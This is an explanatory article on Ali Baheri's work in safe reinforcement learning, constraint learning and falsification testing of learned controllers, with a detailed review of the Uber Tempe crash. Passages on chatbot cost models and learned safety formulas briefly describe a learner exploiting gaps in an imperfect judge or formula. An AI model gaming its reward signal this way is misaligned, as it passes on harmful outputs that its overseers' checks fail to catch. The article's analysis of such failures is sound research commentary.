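# Ali Baheri on safe reinforcement learning and verifying autonomous systems

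## Ali Baheri's career and stated view of AI safety

Ali Baheri is an assistant professor of mechanical engineering at Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) and leads its Safe AI Lab. Baheri studies how to train machines that learn part of their behaviour from data, such as self-driving cars, aircraft and robots, to stay within safety limits, and how to find, before anyone relies on them, the situations in which they will fail. Some later papers use optimal transport, a branch of mathematics for comparing probability distributions, to handle risk. Baheri came to this work from control engineering, the discipline of making physical systems behave as intended. Control engineers usually define safety as a limit on something they can measure.

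### From wind turbines to learned controllers

Baheri earned a master's degree at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette and a doctorate at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. Baheri's doctoral dissertation, *Real-Time Control and Optimal Plant Design for Renewable Energy Systems* (2018), appeared under the longer name Khayat Baheri Irani. Much of it concerns tethered turbines that fly at heights of up to about 600 metres, where the wind is stronger and steadier than near the ground. The best height changes through the day, but moving the turbine uses energy, and the controller cannot try every height to find the best one.

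Baheri's answer was Bayesian optimisation, a way of finding the best input to a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. The method fits a statistical model to the trials made so far. The model predicts the result for any untried input and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and a selection rule uses both to pick the next trial. One common rule picks the input with the highest expected improvement. Suppose lower scores are better, the lowest so far is 0.20, and the model gives a new input an equal chance of scoring 0.10 or 0.40. The input would improve on the lowest score by 0.10 half the time and otherwise not at all, so its expected improvement is 0.05. In a comparison over one week, a turbine whose height was set by this method produced more net energy than one at any of three fixed heights, including a height optimised in advance. Baheri later used Bayesian optimisation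 to look for the inputs on which a controller performs worst.

Baheri began working on automated driving as a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, in a partnership with Ford. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019) used Ford funding to train a simulated car to drive on a three-lane highway. By then Baheri had moved to West Virginia University as a research assistant professor. Baheri then moved into aviation and space work. In *WVU engineer earns federal award for safety validation of AI-based avionic systems*, Miller and Uphold (2021) reported a $400,000 grant from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). West Virginia University's *WVU engineers address NASA problems through artificial intelligence* (2022) announced $100,000 from NASA, shared with Piyush Mehta, for diagnosing faults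 on board spacecraft.

Baheri was then a visiting scholar at Stanford's Intelligent Systems Laboratory before joining RIT. A third-party copy of Baheri's *Curriculum Vitae* dates the Michigan post to 2018–2019, the West Virginia post to 2019–2022, the Stanford visit to 2022–2023 and the start at RIT to 2023. RIT's *Baheri awarded grant for safety of symmetry-aware AI systems* (September 2026) lists Baheri as an assistant professor and announces a new project on AI for defence systems.

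### The basic concepts

A learning-enabled system is a machine, such as a car or an aircraft, with at least one component trained on data. In Baheri's work that component is usually a controller, and it is usually trained by reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. At each step the agent observes a state (such as its own speed and the distance to the car ahead), takes an action such as braking, and receives a number as its reward. The agent's policy, often a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

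Reward alone can teach dangerous habits. A car that earns reward for speed has a reason to follow too closely. Constrained RL therefore keeps a second account, a cost that rises when the agent breaks a rule, and sets a limit on it:

maximise J_R(policy) subject to J_C(policy) ≤ d

Here J_R is the policy's average reward, J_C is its average cost, and d is the highest average cost the designer will accept. Because the constraint limits only the average, a policy that crashes once in every hundred drives satisfies it if each collision has a cost of 1 and d is 0.01.

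The cost must be based on an exact rule, called a safety specification, that states what the system must always or never do. Baheri often writes specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. STL has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", so "for the next 60 seconds, always keep more than 5 metres from the car ahead" becomes a formula a computer can check. The computer can also calculate a run's robustness value, which measures how far the run is from breaking the specification and is negative if the run broke it. For an "always" rule like this one, it subtracts the limit from the measured gap at every instant and keeps the smallest result. A run whose smallest gap is 7 metres scores +2, and one whose smallest gap is 4 metres scores −1. The score doesn't depend on how long a violation lasts, so a car that dips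 to 4 metres for a moment and a car that stays there for a minute both get −1.

Engineers can use robustness values to search for counterexamples, which are situations where the system violates its specification. This is called falsification. The search program varies starting positions, weather or the behaviour of other drivers, favouring changes that lower the robustness value. Bayesian optimisation suits this search because each simulated run takes time. Finding no counterexample proves little, because the search may have missed one. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a model of the system meets the specification in every case covered, but the proof applies only to the model. Falsification in a simulator also depends on simulator fidelity, meaning how closely the simulator reproduces the real system. Baheri has written an essay on that problem.

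### Safety as reaching a goal within limits

Baheri's broadest public account of safety is in *Evolving AI Decision-Making*, the slides for a talk at RIT in March 2024. Baheri (2024) defined safety in RL as a system's ability to achieve its objectives while satisfying safety constraints. This definition includes performance, so a car that never leaves the garage does not meet it, even though the car obeys every traffic rule. For this reason, Baheri reports rewards beside costs and looks for policies that one slide calls "not trivially safe".

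In the talk, Baheri described the tasks of three kinds of machine as goals with constraints, using the same expression for expected reward each time and changing only the words around it. A self-driving car should reach its destination at a high average speed while obeying speed limits and traffic signs and keeping a safe following distance. A robot should help people in a shared workspace while keeping its distance from them, limiting its power and speed, and staying inside a designated area. A chatbot should respond to users' prompts while avoiding discriminatory or offensive answers, filtering inappropriate text and limiting misinformation.

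Most of Baheri's argument concerned where constraints come from. Designers usually take them from experts or extract them from data, and then fix them. Baheri objected that expert knowledge goes out of date, that extracting limits from data requires a long history of records, and that fixed limits cannot adapt when the environment changes. Baheri illustrated this with Frozen Lake, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. In Baheri's version, the lake changes over time, so a map of safe squares made at the start becomes inaccurate. Baheri also gave examples where nobody can supply the limits at all, including uncharted places, places too dangerous to explore repeatedly, and places where gathering the data would itself create risk.

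The proposed remedy was to learn the limits and the policy together, with a human expert labelling runs as safe or unsafe. This suits the changing lake better than the uncharted place, because someone must still collect examples of unsafe behaviour, and these are hard to get where exploration is dangerous. A good simulator would help, but building one requires a lot of the knowledge that is missing. Baheri acknowledged much of this on a slide of limitations, which listed the need for some initial labelled data, a template for the rule and manual labelling by an expert, and ended with "No guarantees of a safe policy".

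Baheri was also wary of fixed rules in earlier work. In the highway paper, Baheri and colleagues argued that handwritten rules cannot cover the variety of other drivers' behaviour and may also restrict a car more than necessary. Their system kept a handwritten minimum gap but added a neural network that predicted the next few states of the traffic. It checked those predictions against the same gap, so engineers still defined what counted as dangerous. Baheri and Mehta made a related complaint about satellites in the West Virginia University announcement. Preset thresholds switch a spacecraft into a safe mode when something goes wrong, and scientific data collection stops until people on the ground diagnose the fault. Such rules work well for faults that engineers foresaw but much less well for faults nobody has seen. The project aimed to "discover the most likely faults and scenarios in a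 simulated environment" before deployment.

In the highway paper, Baheri and colleagues reported that their added predictor reduced collisions, but cautioned that in driving and other uses where a failure can be dangerous, "even a single collision is not acceptable". That standard is an awkward fit for constrained RL, which limits only an average. Setting d to zero would resolve this in theory, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if violations have no chance of happening. Showing that a system meets that limit is difficult, because even a thousand independent test drives without a collision are consistent, at the usual 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. The remark is best read as an aim, since Baheri and colleagues wrote that their goal was to reduce the number of collisions further.

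### The Uber crash

Baheri used the death of Elaine Herzberg as a real-world example of a fixed constraint that failed. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. On a slide, Baheri cited reports that the crash happened because the self-driving system could not detect "jaywalkers" and failed to classify her as a pedestrian. He added that the system's design did not account for pedestrians who jaywalk.

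That last point is correct. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, wrote in its *Vehicle Automation Report* that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software also never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. But it did detect her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a different cause.

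The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
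| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. It would then brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. By then it was too late, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other.

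The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while she streamed a television show on her phone. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. They listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing also contributed, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

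The case therefore supports Baheri's argument only in part. Uber's designers left out something important, but the street had not changed, and they could easily have obtained the missing knowledge. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained operators for this. Investigators concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk.

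A learned constraint might not have saved Herzberg either. The car already had instructions to avoid anything in its predicted path, but the prediction was wrong. An STL rule like those Baheri writes, applied to the same predicted paths, could have returned a score well above zero until about a second and a half before impact. Uber's repairs were more ordinary. Its engineers made the software keep an object's history when the object's class changed, allowed for jaywalkers, removed the one-second pause and let the car brake even when braking would only make a crash less severe. When Uber replayed the sensor data through its September 2018 software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

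The crash makes a stronger case for the failure searches that Baheri also works on. A search that placed pedestrians in mid-block would have had a fair chance of exposing the lost history, provided that someone had thought to include them. The distracted operator is harder to fit in, because a goal with constraints describes the driving policy, and several of the failures in Tempe lay in how the company staffed and supervised its tests.

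### Can harm from a chatbot be a cost?

For a car, the cost in constrained RL starts from a measurement. Engineers can agree that a gap was 4 metres even if they disagree about whether 5 is enough. Baheri's constraints for chatbots concern offensiveness and misinformation, which no sensor can measure, so somebody has to judge each answer. A developer can collect many human judgements, train a second model to imitate them, and use its score as the cost. The formula then works as before, maximising helpfulness while keeping the average harm score below d.

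The formula then limits the judging model's score. If that model misses some kind of harmful answer, training won't discourage answers of that kind, and will favour them where they earn more reward. The model may also give similar scores to a slur quoted in a history lesson and the same slur aimed at a user. People can often judge whether an answer is offensive by reading it with the prompt, but they must know the facts to judge whether it is false. "Limit misinformation" also implies a tolerance, a value of d that someone would have to choose and defend.

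Averaging can also hide rare failures. If a chatbot answers a million harmless questions about cooking and a few hundred from people in distress, its average harm can stay very low even if it answers the people in distress badly every time. A separate limit for each type of request would help, but only for types the developer has thought of, so Baheri's objection to fixing constraints in advance would still apply.

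The chatbot example in the talk shows how broadly Baheri thinks the method applies, but the slides contain no chatbot experiment and no method for scoring a chatbot. The evidence so far comes from three simulated movement tasks where the unknown limit was a position or a speed. The method starts from a template with blanks for numbers, such as "always keep x below some value", and a constraint on misinformation does not take that form.

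### Trust, certification and regulation

Baheri's clearest public remarks on regulation concern aircraft. Speaking to Miller and Uphold in 2021 about the FAA grant, Baheri said that AI methods do not fit the agency's existing certification guidelines, which rely on extensive testing and were not written with learning-based systems in mind. The project, with Honeywell Aerospace and George Washington University as partners, was to combine checks before flight with monitoring during flight. Baheri expected that, if it worked, it would speed up testing, lower its cost and give the FAA "a viable path" to certifying such systems. Baheri also said that "we need to trust AI systems if we aim to employ them" in applications where a failure could be dangerous, such as avionics.

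Baheri was speaking as an engineer about one regulator and one kind of product. Baheri wanted certification to adapt so that learned systems could pass it on the basis of evidence, but did not say in that interview whether some systems should be banned altogether or how governments should treat AI in general. The interview, the NASA announcement, the highway paper and the 2024 slides do not mention extinction risk or superintelligence, and that omission does not show what Baheri thinks of either.

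## Simulation experiments on training safer policies

Baheri's training experiments all took place in simulators, where crashes do no harm and a program can crash thousands of times as it learns. In the highway studies, engineers specified the safe gap between cars. In later work with Lunet Yifru of West Virginia University, the program had to learn the safety limit itself while also learning to stay within it.

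### A highway car with two safety checks

The 2019 highway system controls one car on a three-lane road with up to six others around it. At each step, the system receives 20 numbers. Eighteen describe the nearest vehicles, including their distance and speed relative to the car, and the other two are the car's speed and its position across the road. The system then picks one of eight actions, such as accelerating, braking hard or changing lanes. Baheri and colleagues rewarded it for staying close to a desired speed and lane position and for keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

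The learner is a double deep Q-network. It estimates the total future reward after each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The highest of several noisy estimates is often too high by chance, so the "double" version uses one network to choose the action and another to score it.

Before the car acts, a handcrafted rule checks the gap to other traffic:

gap − T_min × closing speed > minimum gap

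T_min is a safety margin in seconds. Suppose it is 2 seconds, the minimum gap is 5 metres and the car is closing at 10 metres per second. With a gap of 30 metres, the left side is 10 and the action goes ahead. With a gap of 22 metres, the left side is 2, so the program substitutes a safer action. The program brakes hard if a collision is very close, brakes normally if there is more time, and otherwise holds the car's speed.

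This rule checks only the current state. A car in the next lane travelling at the same speed has a closing speed of zero and passes the check, yet it may cut in a second later. Baheri and colleagues therefore added a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. They trained a car without the network, recorded that car's driving, and used the recordings to teach the network to predict the next few states. If any predicted state breaks the gap rule, the learner receives a large negative reward. This penalty only affects what the car learns and, unlike the handcrafted rule, can't override its actions immediately.

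Dangerous moments become rarer as driving improves, so the learner could forget them. To prevent this, the program stores dangerous and ordinary experiences separately and draws half of each training batch from each store.

Baheri and colleagues trained the car for 3,500 episodes of up to 200 steps and then tested it 3,000 times. Both policies in the final comparison used the handcrafted rule, so the comparison isolates the predictor's effect. Adding the predictor led to "significantly fewer collisions", but some still occurred and were more frequent in heavier traffic. The collision counts appear only in a bar chart, and the text gives no margin of error or statistical test, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

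The predictor was also limited by its training data, as Baheri and colleagues recognised. It learned from recordings of an earlier policy's driving, and a car that drives differently will meet situations missing from those recordings. They proposed retraining the predictor about every hundred episodes.

### Predicting several futures

If the car ahead is equally likely to stay in its lane or move left, a network trained to minimise its average error will tend to predict a position between the two, which can be misleading. Baheri (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Density Network*, replaced the single prediction with a weighted set of three bell curves, each representing one way the drive might continue. The learner received a penalty if any of the three futures broke the gap rule.

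The penalty gives unlikely futures the same weight as likely ones. This is cautious, but it may also teach the car to avoid manoeuvres that are nearly always safe. The published algorithm also has no step that replaces an unsafe action, so training relies only on penalties, including one for breaking the gap rule.

After 3,000 training episodes, Baheri ran 3,000 tests with 6 to 24 vehicles. The new policy earned more reward and had fewer collisions than policies that used one prediction or none. The paper again shows the results in charts, and its text gives no collision counts or measures of uncertainty.

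### Learning the limit along with the policy

Baheri's objection to fixed constraints led to experiments in which the learner is not given the constraints. In *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yifru and Baheri (2023) began with small grids where an agent had to reach an unknown place by an unknown deadline. An outer program evolved STL formulas, keeping those that best separated safe runs from unsafe ones, and an inner program learned to satisfy the current formula. Unsafe runs fell from 73.2% to 1.2% on a 6×6 grid, but 11.1% of runs were still unsafe on a 10×10 grid, down from 91.4%.

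They also offered a proof that the two programs converge together. It shows that the search for a formula succeeds if the policy is already optimal, and that the policy becomes optimal if the formula is already right. Neither condition holds at the start, so the proof does not show that the whole loop will succeed.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, moved to continuous motion and made the search easier. They supplied the formula as a template, with only its numbers left blank. The method starts with ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones, and then repeats four steps:

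1. Bayesian optimisation fills in the blanks. It looks for numbers that minimise the average of two error rates: the share of safe runs that the formula rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts. A formula that rejects 2 of 10 safe runs and accepts 1 of 10 unsafe runs scores (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15.
2. An RL program trains a policy, with a cost of 1 for every step that breaks the formula.
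3. The policy produces 50 new runs, and a human expert labels each one safe or unsafe.
4. If enough of the runs are safe, the process stops. Otherwise the new labels join the data and the next round begins.

The second step uses the Lagrangian method, which combines reward and cost into a single score:

J_R(policy) − λ × (J_C(policy) − d)

The multiplier λ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. Suppose that the cost limit d is zero, a reckless policy earns 100 with a cost of 20, and a careful policy earns 60 with no cost. The careful policy scores 60 whatever λ is, while the reckless policy scores 80 if λ is 1 and 40 if λ is 3. Researchers don't need to know the right value of λ in advance, because the program keeps raising it while the cost is above the limit. Yifru and Baheri set the limit to zero, so λ could never fall.

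They combined this method with TD3, an RL algorithm for continuous actions such as the force applied to a joint. TD3 trains two networks to estimate future reward and uses the lower estimate, which reduces overestimation. The Lagrangian version adds another network to estimate future cost.

Yifru and Baheri tested the method on three tasks. In the first, a robot earned reward for circling quickly near the edge of an area, but had to stay between two boundaries at unknown positions. In the second, it drove to a series of goals among eight round hazards, whose centres had 16 unknown coordinates in total. In the third, a simulated running animal called the half cheetah had to obey one unknown speed limit. For comparison, they also trained one policy with no constraint and another with the true limits. The table gives reward and violations per episode, averaged over three random seeds.

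| Task | No constraint | True limits known | Limits learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 111.3 reward, 390.3 violations | 54.90 reward, 1.41 violations | 57.02 reward, 8.39 violations |
| Goal | 28.2 reward, 48.8 violations | 11.5 reward, 4.9 violations | 16.5 reward, 24.3 violations |
| Half cheetah | 10,371.1 reward, 957.6 violations | 2,676.1 reward, 1.67 violations | 2,114.7 reward, 0.62 violations |

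The method removed about 98% of violations on the circle task and nearly all of them on the half cheetah task. On the goal task it removed only half, leaving about five times as many as the policy that knew the limits committed. Yifru and Baheri concluded that their method's performance "closely mirrors" that of the policy that knew the limits, which overstates its result on the goal task.

The learned limits help explain the difference. On the circle, the true boundaries were at −1.20 and 1.0, and the program learned −0.93 and 1.064. It was too strict on the left and slightly too lenient on the right, where the reward for moving outwards encouraged the robot to use the extra space. On the goal task, the program placed the centre of one hazard at (−2.3, 1.04) instead of (−1.9, 1.0). That error is about as large as the hazard's radius, so the learned circle covers only about two-fifths of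 the real hazard.

The goal formula still misclassified only 5.3% of labelled runs. A formula that classifies past runs accurately can guide training badly, because training rewards the learner for exploiting any gap in the formula. The stopping rule was also looser for this task, since the process could end once more than 75% of runs were safe, compared with 90% for the other two tasks.

A program labelled every run using the true limits, so all the labels were correct, and the template had exactly the right form. The experiments therefore tested whether the method could recover missing numbers under ideal conditions. A human expert would have had to label about 450 runs for the circle, 850 for the goal task and 300 for the half cheetah, and would probably have made some mistakes. Yifru and Baheri did not report the spread across the three seeds for these averages, or specify whether they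 counted their method's violations against the true limits or the learned ones. This matters for the half cheetah, whose learned speed limit was about 4% too high.

### Penalties and blocked actions

Yifru and Baheri acknowledged that their method does not guarantee a safe policy. The main objection to this approach is that a penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. In the example above, the reckless policy scores higher whenever λ is below 2. Raising λ helps, but the learner has to break the rule during training to discover the penalty, and may misjudge it in situations it has rarely met.

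The alternative to penalties is to block unsafe actions before they happen. A shield limits the learner to actions that pass a safety check. Action projection lets the learner choose any action, then changes an unsafe choice to the nearest safe one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explained that these methods, which guarantee safety, cannot be used without a model that covers every relevant danger. Penalties need no such model, because the learner learns about danger from experience.

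Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that gives the agent a risk budget. The shield first calculates, for every state, an upper estimate of the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The agent starts with a budget of, say, 1%, and with each action it must divide what is left among the possible next states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and even the best policy has a 2% risk from A and a 0.1% risk from B. The average risk is 1.05%, so an agent with a 1% budget cannot simply take that action.

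The shielded agent stayed within its allowance throughout training in several grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pacman with more than 100,000 states. A Lagrangian learner also appeared to learn the constraints but earned less reward. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledged that the method makes a strong assumption by requiring knowledge of how actions lead to danger.

Projection has a different problem, which is that it can turn several unsafe requests into the same safe action. If the highest safe acceleration is 1 metre per second squared, requests for 3 and for 5 both become 1 and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 3 was closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. In its tests, a penalty based on the size of the correction often improved learning,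 even though the filter already kept every action safe. Building the filter into the policy itself sometimes gave better results, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared a Lagrangian learner with an action checker, which goes through the learner's actions in order of preference and takes the first that passes a safety test. The table shows the share of simulated drives without a collision.

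| Situation | Ordinary RL | Lagrangian | Action checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% |
| Two lanes, with cars forcing their way in | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% |

The checker was clearly safer in normal traffic, but these results probably make Lagrangian methods look weaker than they are. The Lagrangian learner was not Baheri's algorithm, and it crashed more often than ordinary RL on merging and exiting, which suggests that it trained badly on those tasks.

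The last row shows that a checker protects less well when its model fails. A test based on safe following distance assumes that danger comes from a car braking ahead, so it offers much less protection when a neighbouring car suddenly changes lanes. Yan and colleagues' own method did better, but still crashed in 13.4% of drives on a wider road with such cars. The gap rule in the 2019 highway system had a similar weakness.

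Blocking unsafe actions with a shield is therefore the better choice when engineers can describe the danger accurately. Yifru and Baheri studied cases where engineers cannot, so a shield would have no reliable rule to enforce. A learned formula could supply part of what the shield needs, but the shield would then enforce any mistakes in the formula, such as a hazard marked in the wrong place.

### Learning from recorded data

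Two of Baheri's 2025 papers train policies on existing records to avoid dangerous trial and error. *Implicit Constraint-Aware Off-Policy Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Baheri, 2025) used a simulated advertising auction and assumed that a higher bid is always worth at least as much as a lower one. Projecting the program's value estimates onto that rule left no violations of it, while a soft penalty left about 154. However, the auction's formulas contradict the assumption. For a mid-range query with a cost of 0.4, raising the bid from half the budget to all of it lowers the expected reward from about 0.58 to 0.50. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (Pandian and Baheri, 2025) addressed records damaged by faulty sensors or deliberate tampering. Its program compares each recorded run with a smaller trusted set, then learns mostly from the runs that resemble it. In four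 simulated movement tasks, the program kept more than 80% of its performance with up to 60% of the runs corrupted. Pandian and Baheri also proved an error bound that does not worsen with corruption, but at the settings they used, the proof covers corruption only up to 50%.

### From the simulator to the road

Experiments like these are useful for comparing training methods because two policies can face the same traffic thousands of times. A method that fails in a simple simulator is also a poor candidate for a real car. The highway studies are some evidence that predicting traffic helps, but repeated training runs with published collision counts would strengthen it.

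The simulations cannot establish how often a real car would crash. Even 3,000 tests without a collision could not rule out a collision rate of about 1 in 1,000, and they would cover only short drives among the kinds of drivers the researchers had programmed.

The simulation also made driving easier than it is on a real road. Baheri and colleagues modelled each vehicle as a moving point, leaving out tyre grip and the delay between a command and the car's response. The program received the correct positions and speeds of nearby vehicles instead of having to detect them with cameras or radar, so the simulation could not reproduce the tracking failure behind the Uber crash.

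The training method depends on simulation because half of every batch comes from dangerous experiences that nobody could collect safely on a public road. A policy trained this way must work on its first real drive, and how much the conditions there differ from those in training depends on the simulator's fidelity. None of these experiments tested the move from simulation to real driving.

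## Searching for failures and verifying learned controllers

Baheri's failure searches begin with a controller that someone has already trained. A search program treats falsification as a minimisation problem:

find the e that minimises ρ(e)

Here e is a list of environment settings, such as the starting speeds of nearby cars, and ρ(e) is the robustness value of the resulting run. Any e with a negative ρ(e) is a counterexample. If the specification joins several rules with "and", the program takes the lowest of their scores, so breaking one rule makes the overall score negative. The program only needs to run the controller, so the method works on neural networks too large or complicated to analyse mathematically.

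### Choosing a test and a simulator

Accurate simulators are often slow. In *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022) let the search for failures switch between an accurate simulator and a faster, rougher one.

Their Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each setting a bell curve of plausible robustness values. A formula called a kernel determines the correlation between the values at two settings, which weakens as the settings get further apart. Suppose the model starts with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 everywhere, and one test gives a robustness of −0.5. At a nearby setting with a correlation of 0.8, the prediction becomes 0.8 × −0.5 = −0.4, and the variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. At a distant setting with a correlation of 0.1, the prediction is −0.05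 and the variance is 0.99, nearly the same as before the test.

A second equation links the simulators:

ρ_i(e) = η_i × ρ_(i−1)(e) + gap_i(e)

ρ_i is the robustness value in one simulator and ρ_(i−1) is the value in the next cheaper one. The constant η_i scales the cheaper result. Another Gaussian process models the gap, which can differ from setting to setting. If η_i is 0.9, a cheap run scores 0.10 and the gap is −0.20, the model predicts 0.09 − 0.20 = −0.11 in the accurate simulator, which is a failure that the cheap one missed.

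For each possible test, the program estimates how much the result would reduce uncertainty about where the worst failure occurs in the accurate simulator. It divides this information gain by the computation the simulator needs and runs the test with the highest ratio. A run with a gain of 0.30 that needs 1 unit of computation has a ratio of 0.30. A run with a gain of 0.90 that needs 5 units has a ratio of 0.18, so the program chooses the first.

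### Savings on three control tasks

Shahrooei and colleagues tested the method on three tasks from Gym, a library of standard RL problems: balancing a pole on a moving cart, driving a weak car up a hill, and landing a spacecraft. In the cart-pole task, the cart had to stay near the centre with limited momentum while the pole stayed within 9 degrees of vertical. They made two less accurate simulators, one by adding noise to the accurate simulator's measurements and the other by rounding them to two decimal places. They assumed that each run used 5 units of resources on the accurate simulator and 1 unit on a less accurate one.

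On cart-pole, each search ran for 30 iterations with 15 random seeds. Compared with standard Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator, the search needed up to 20% fewer runs of that simulator when it also used the noisy one, and 10% fewer on average when it also used the rounded one. At the assumed costs, moving a fifth of the runs from the accurate simulator to a less accurate one lowers the average cost of a run from 5 to 4.2, which saves 16% of the total.

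They also compared how severe the failures were. The table shows the lowest robustness value found, averaged over ten experiments.

| Task | Noisy and accurate simulators | Rounded and accurate simulators | Accurate simulator only | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | −0.1023 | −0.1023 | −0.0994 | −0.0980 |
| Mountain car | −0.05351 | −0.05354 | −0.05144 | −0.04176 |
| Lunar lander | −0.3616 | −0.4920 | −0.5513 | −0.2910 |

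On the cart-pole, the new method beat standard Bayesian optimisation by only about 3% and random search by about 4%. With no measure of spread, chance could explain either result. On the lunar lander, standard Bayesian optimisation found clearly worse failures than the new method, which used about 20% fewer computationally demanding runs.

Shahrooei and colleagues did not report using the most accurate simulator to recheck failures found in the less accurate ones. A noisy measurement can make a safe run look like a failure, so their failure counts may include false alarms.

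### Confirming the failures

Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, corrected this by rerunning the failures from the lower-fidelity simulators and calculating how many were real. They also added a middle level of fidelity and three driving tasks: a highway, a merge and a roundabout.

They calculated the simulators' "costs" instead of assuming them. They multiplied each faster simulator's speed advantage by the similarity of its runs to accurate ones, so a simulator that is ten times faster with a similarity of 0.8 is assigned one-eighth of the accurate simulator's cost. This makes the program less likely to use a fast but misleading simulator. Because the cost also reflects similarity, a 50% saving in cost is not necessarily a 50% saving in computing time.

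The table shows the reported saving per confirmed failure, compared with standard Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator. It also shows the share of runs that still used the accurate simulator.

| Task | Saving, two levels | Accurate runs, two levels | Saving, three levels | Accurate runs, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 32.4% | 23.3% | 49.5% | 23% |
| Lunar lander | 65% | 27.2% | 69% | 29.3% |
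| Highway | 26% | 10.6% | 18% | 8.6% |
| Merge | 2.7% | 8.3% | 58% | 50% |
| Roundabout | 70% | 12.6% | 61% | 14% |

The reported savings for the merge task look reversed. The three-level search used the accurate simulator for half its runs, and Shahrooei and colleagues wrote elsewhere in the paper that it took nearly as much computation on this task as using the accurate simulator alone. They wrote the same about cart-pole, and that also conflicts with their figures.

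Failures found by the mixed searches were more reliable than those found with less accurate simulators alone, by about 26% on cart-pole, 30% on the lunar lander and 12% on the highway. But for the same number of runs, standard Bayesian optimisation on the accurate simulator found more real failures in every task except the lunar lander. The mixed method is therefore useful when computing power limits the search, but less so when engineers can run every test on the accurate simulator.

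Some of the "high-fidelity" simulators are harder versions of the task rather than more exact copies of a real machine. In the cart-pole task, the high-fidelity version pushes the cart with twice the force of the low-fidelity one, and in the merge task it has the most aggressive drivers. Shahrooei and colleagues trained each controller in the high-fidelity version, so a confirmed failure is one that also happens in the simulator used for training.

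### Searching in smaller zones

In *BEACON*, Yancosek and Baheri (2024) tried to improve the search itself, using one simulator. Their program tests 20 combinations of settings and keeps the 5 with the lowest robustness values. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each setting across those 5, and next searches the zone within one standard deviation of the mean. If a setting's values in those 5 are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the next zone runs from about 10.4 to 13.6. Bayesian optimisation picks the tests inside each zone. When two zones bring no improvement, the program moves to an unexplored area.

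They compared BEACON with standard Bayesian optimisation and with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples around its best results. On a simulated F-16's ground-avoidance system, 86.1% of BEACON's tests produced a violation on average, compared with about 79% for Bayesian optimisation and 53.9% for CMA-ES. On an automatic transmission, Bayesian optimisation had the highest rate, at 85.7%, while BEACON's best was 76.5%. On an engine's fuel controller, the rate was between 15% and 17% for all three methods.

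These rates count failing runs, not different kinds of failure, so a program that finds one dangerous situation and repeats it with small changes can score very well while missing all other failures. Engineers who want to repair a controller also need a variety of failures to study.

### Tuning the simulator during the search

Most simulators have many adjustable settings, so choosing between two or three fixed versions leaves out many options. In *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023) proposed two nested searches. The inner search looks for failures in a simulator that takes little compute to run. The outer search adjusts that simulator's settings to bring its runs closer to those of an accurate one across a range of tasks.

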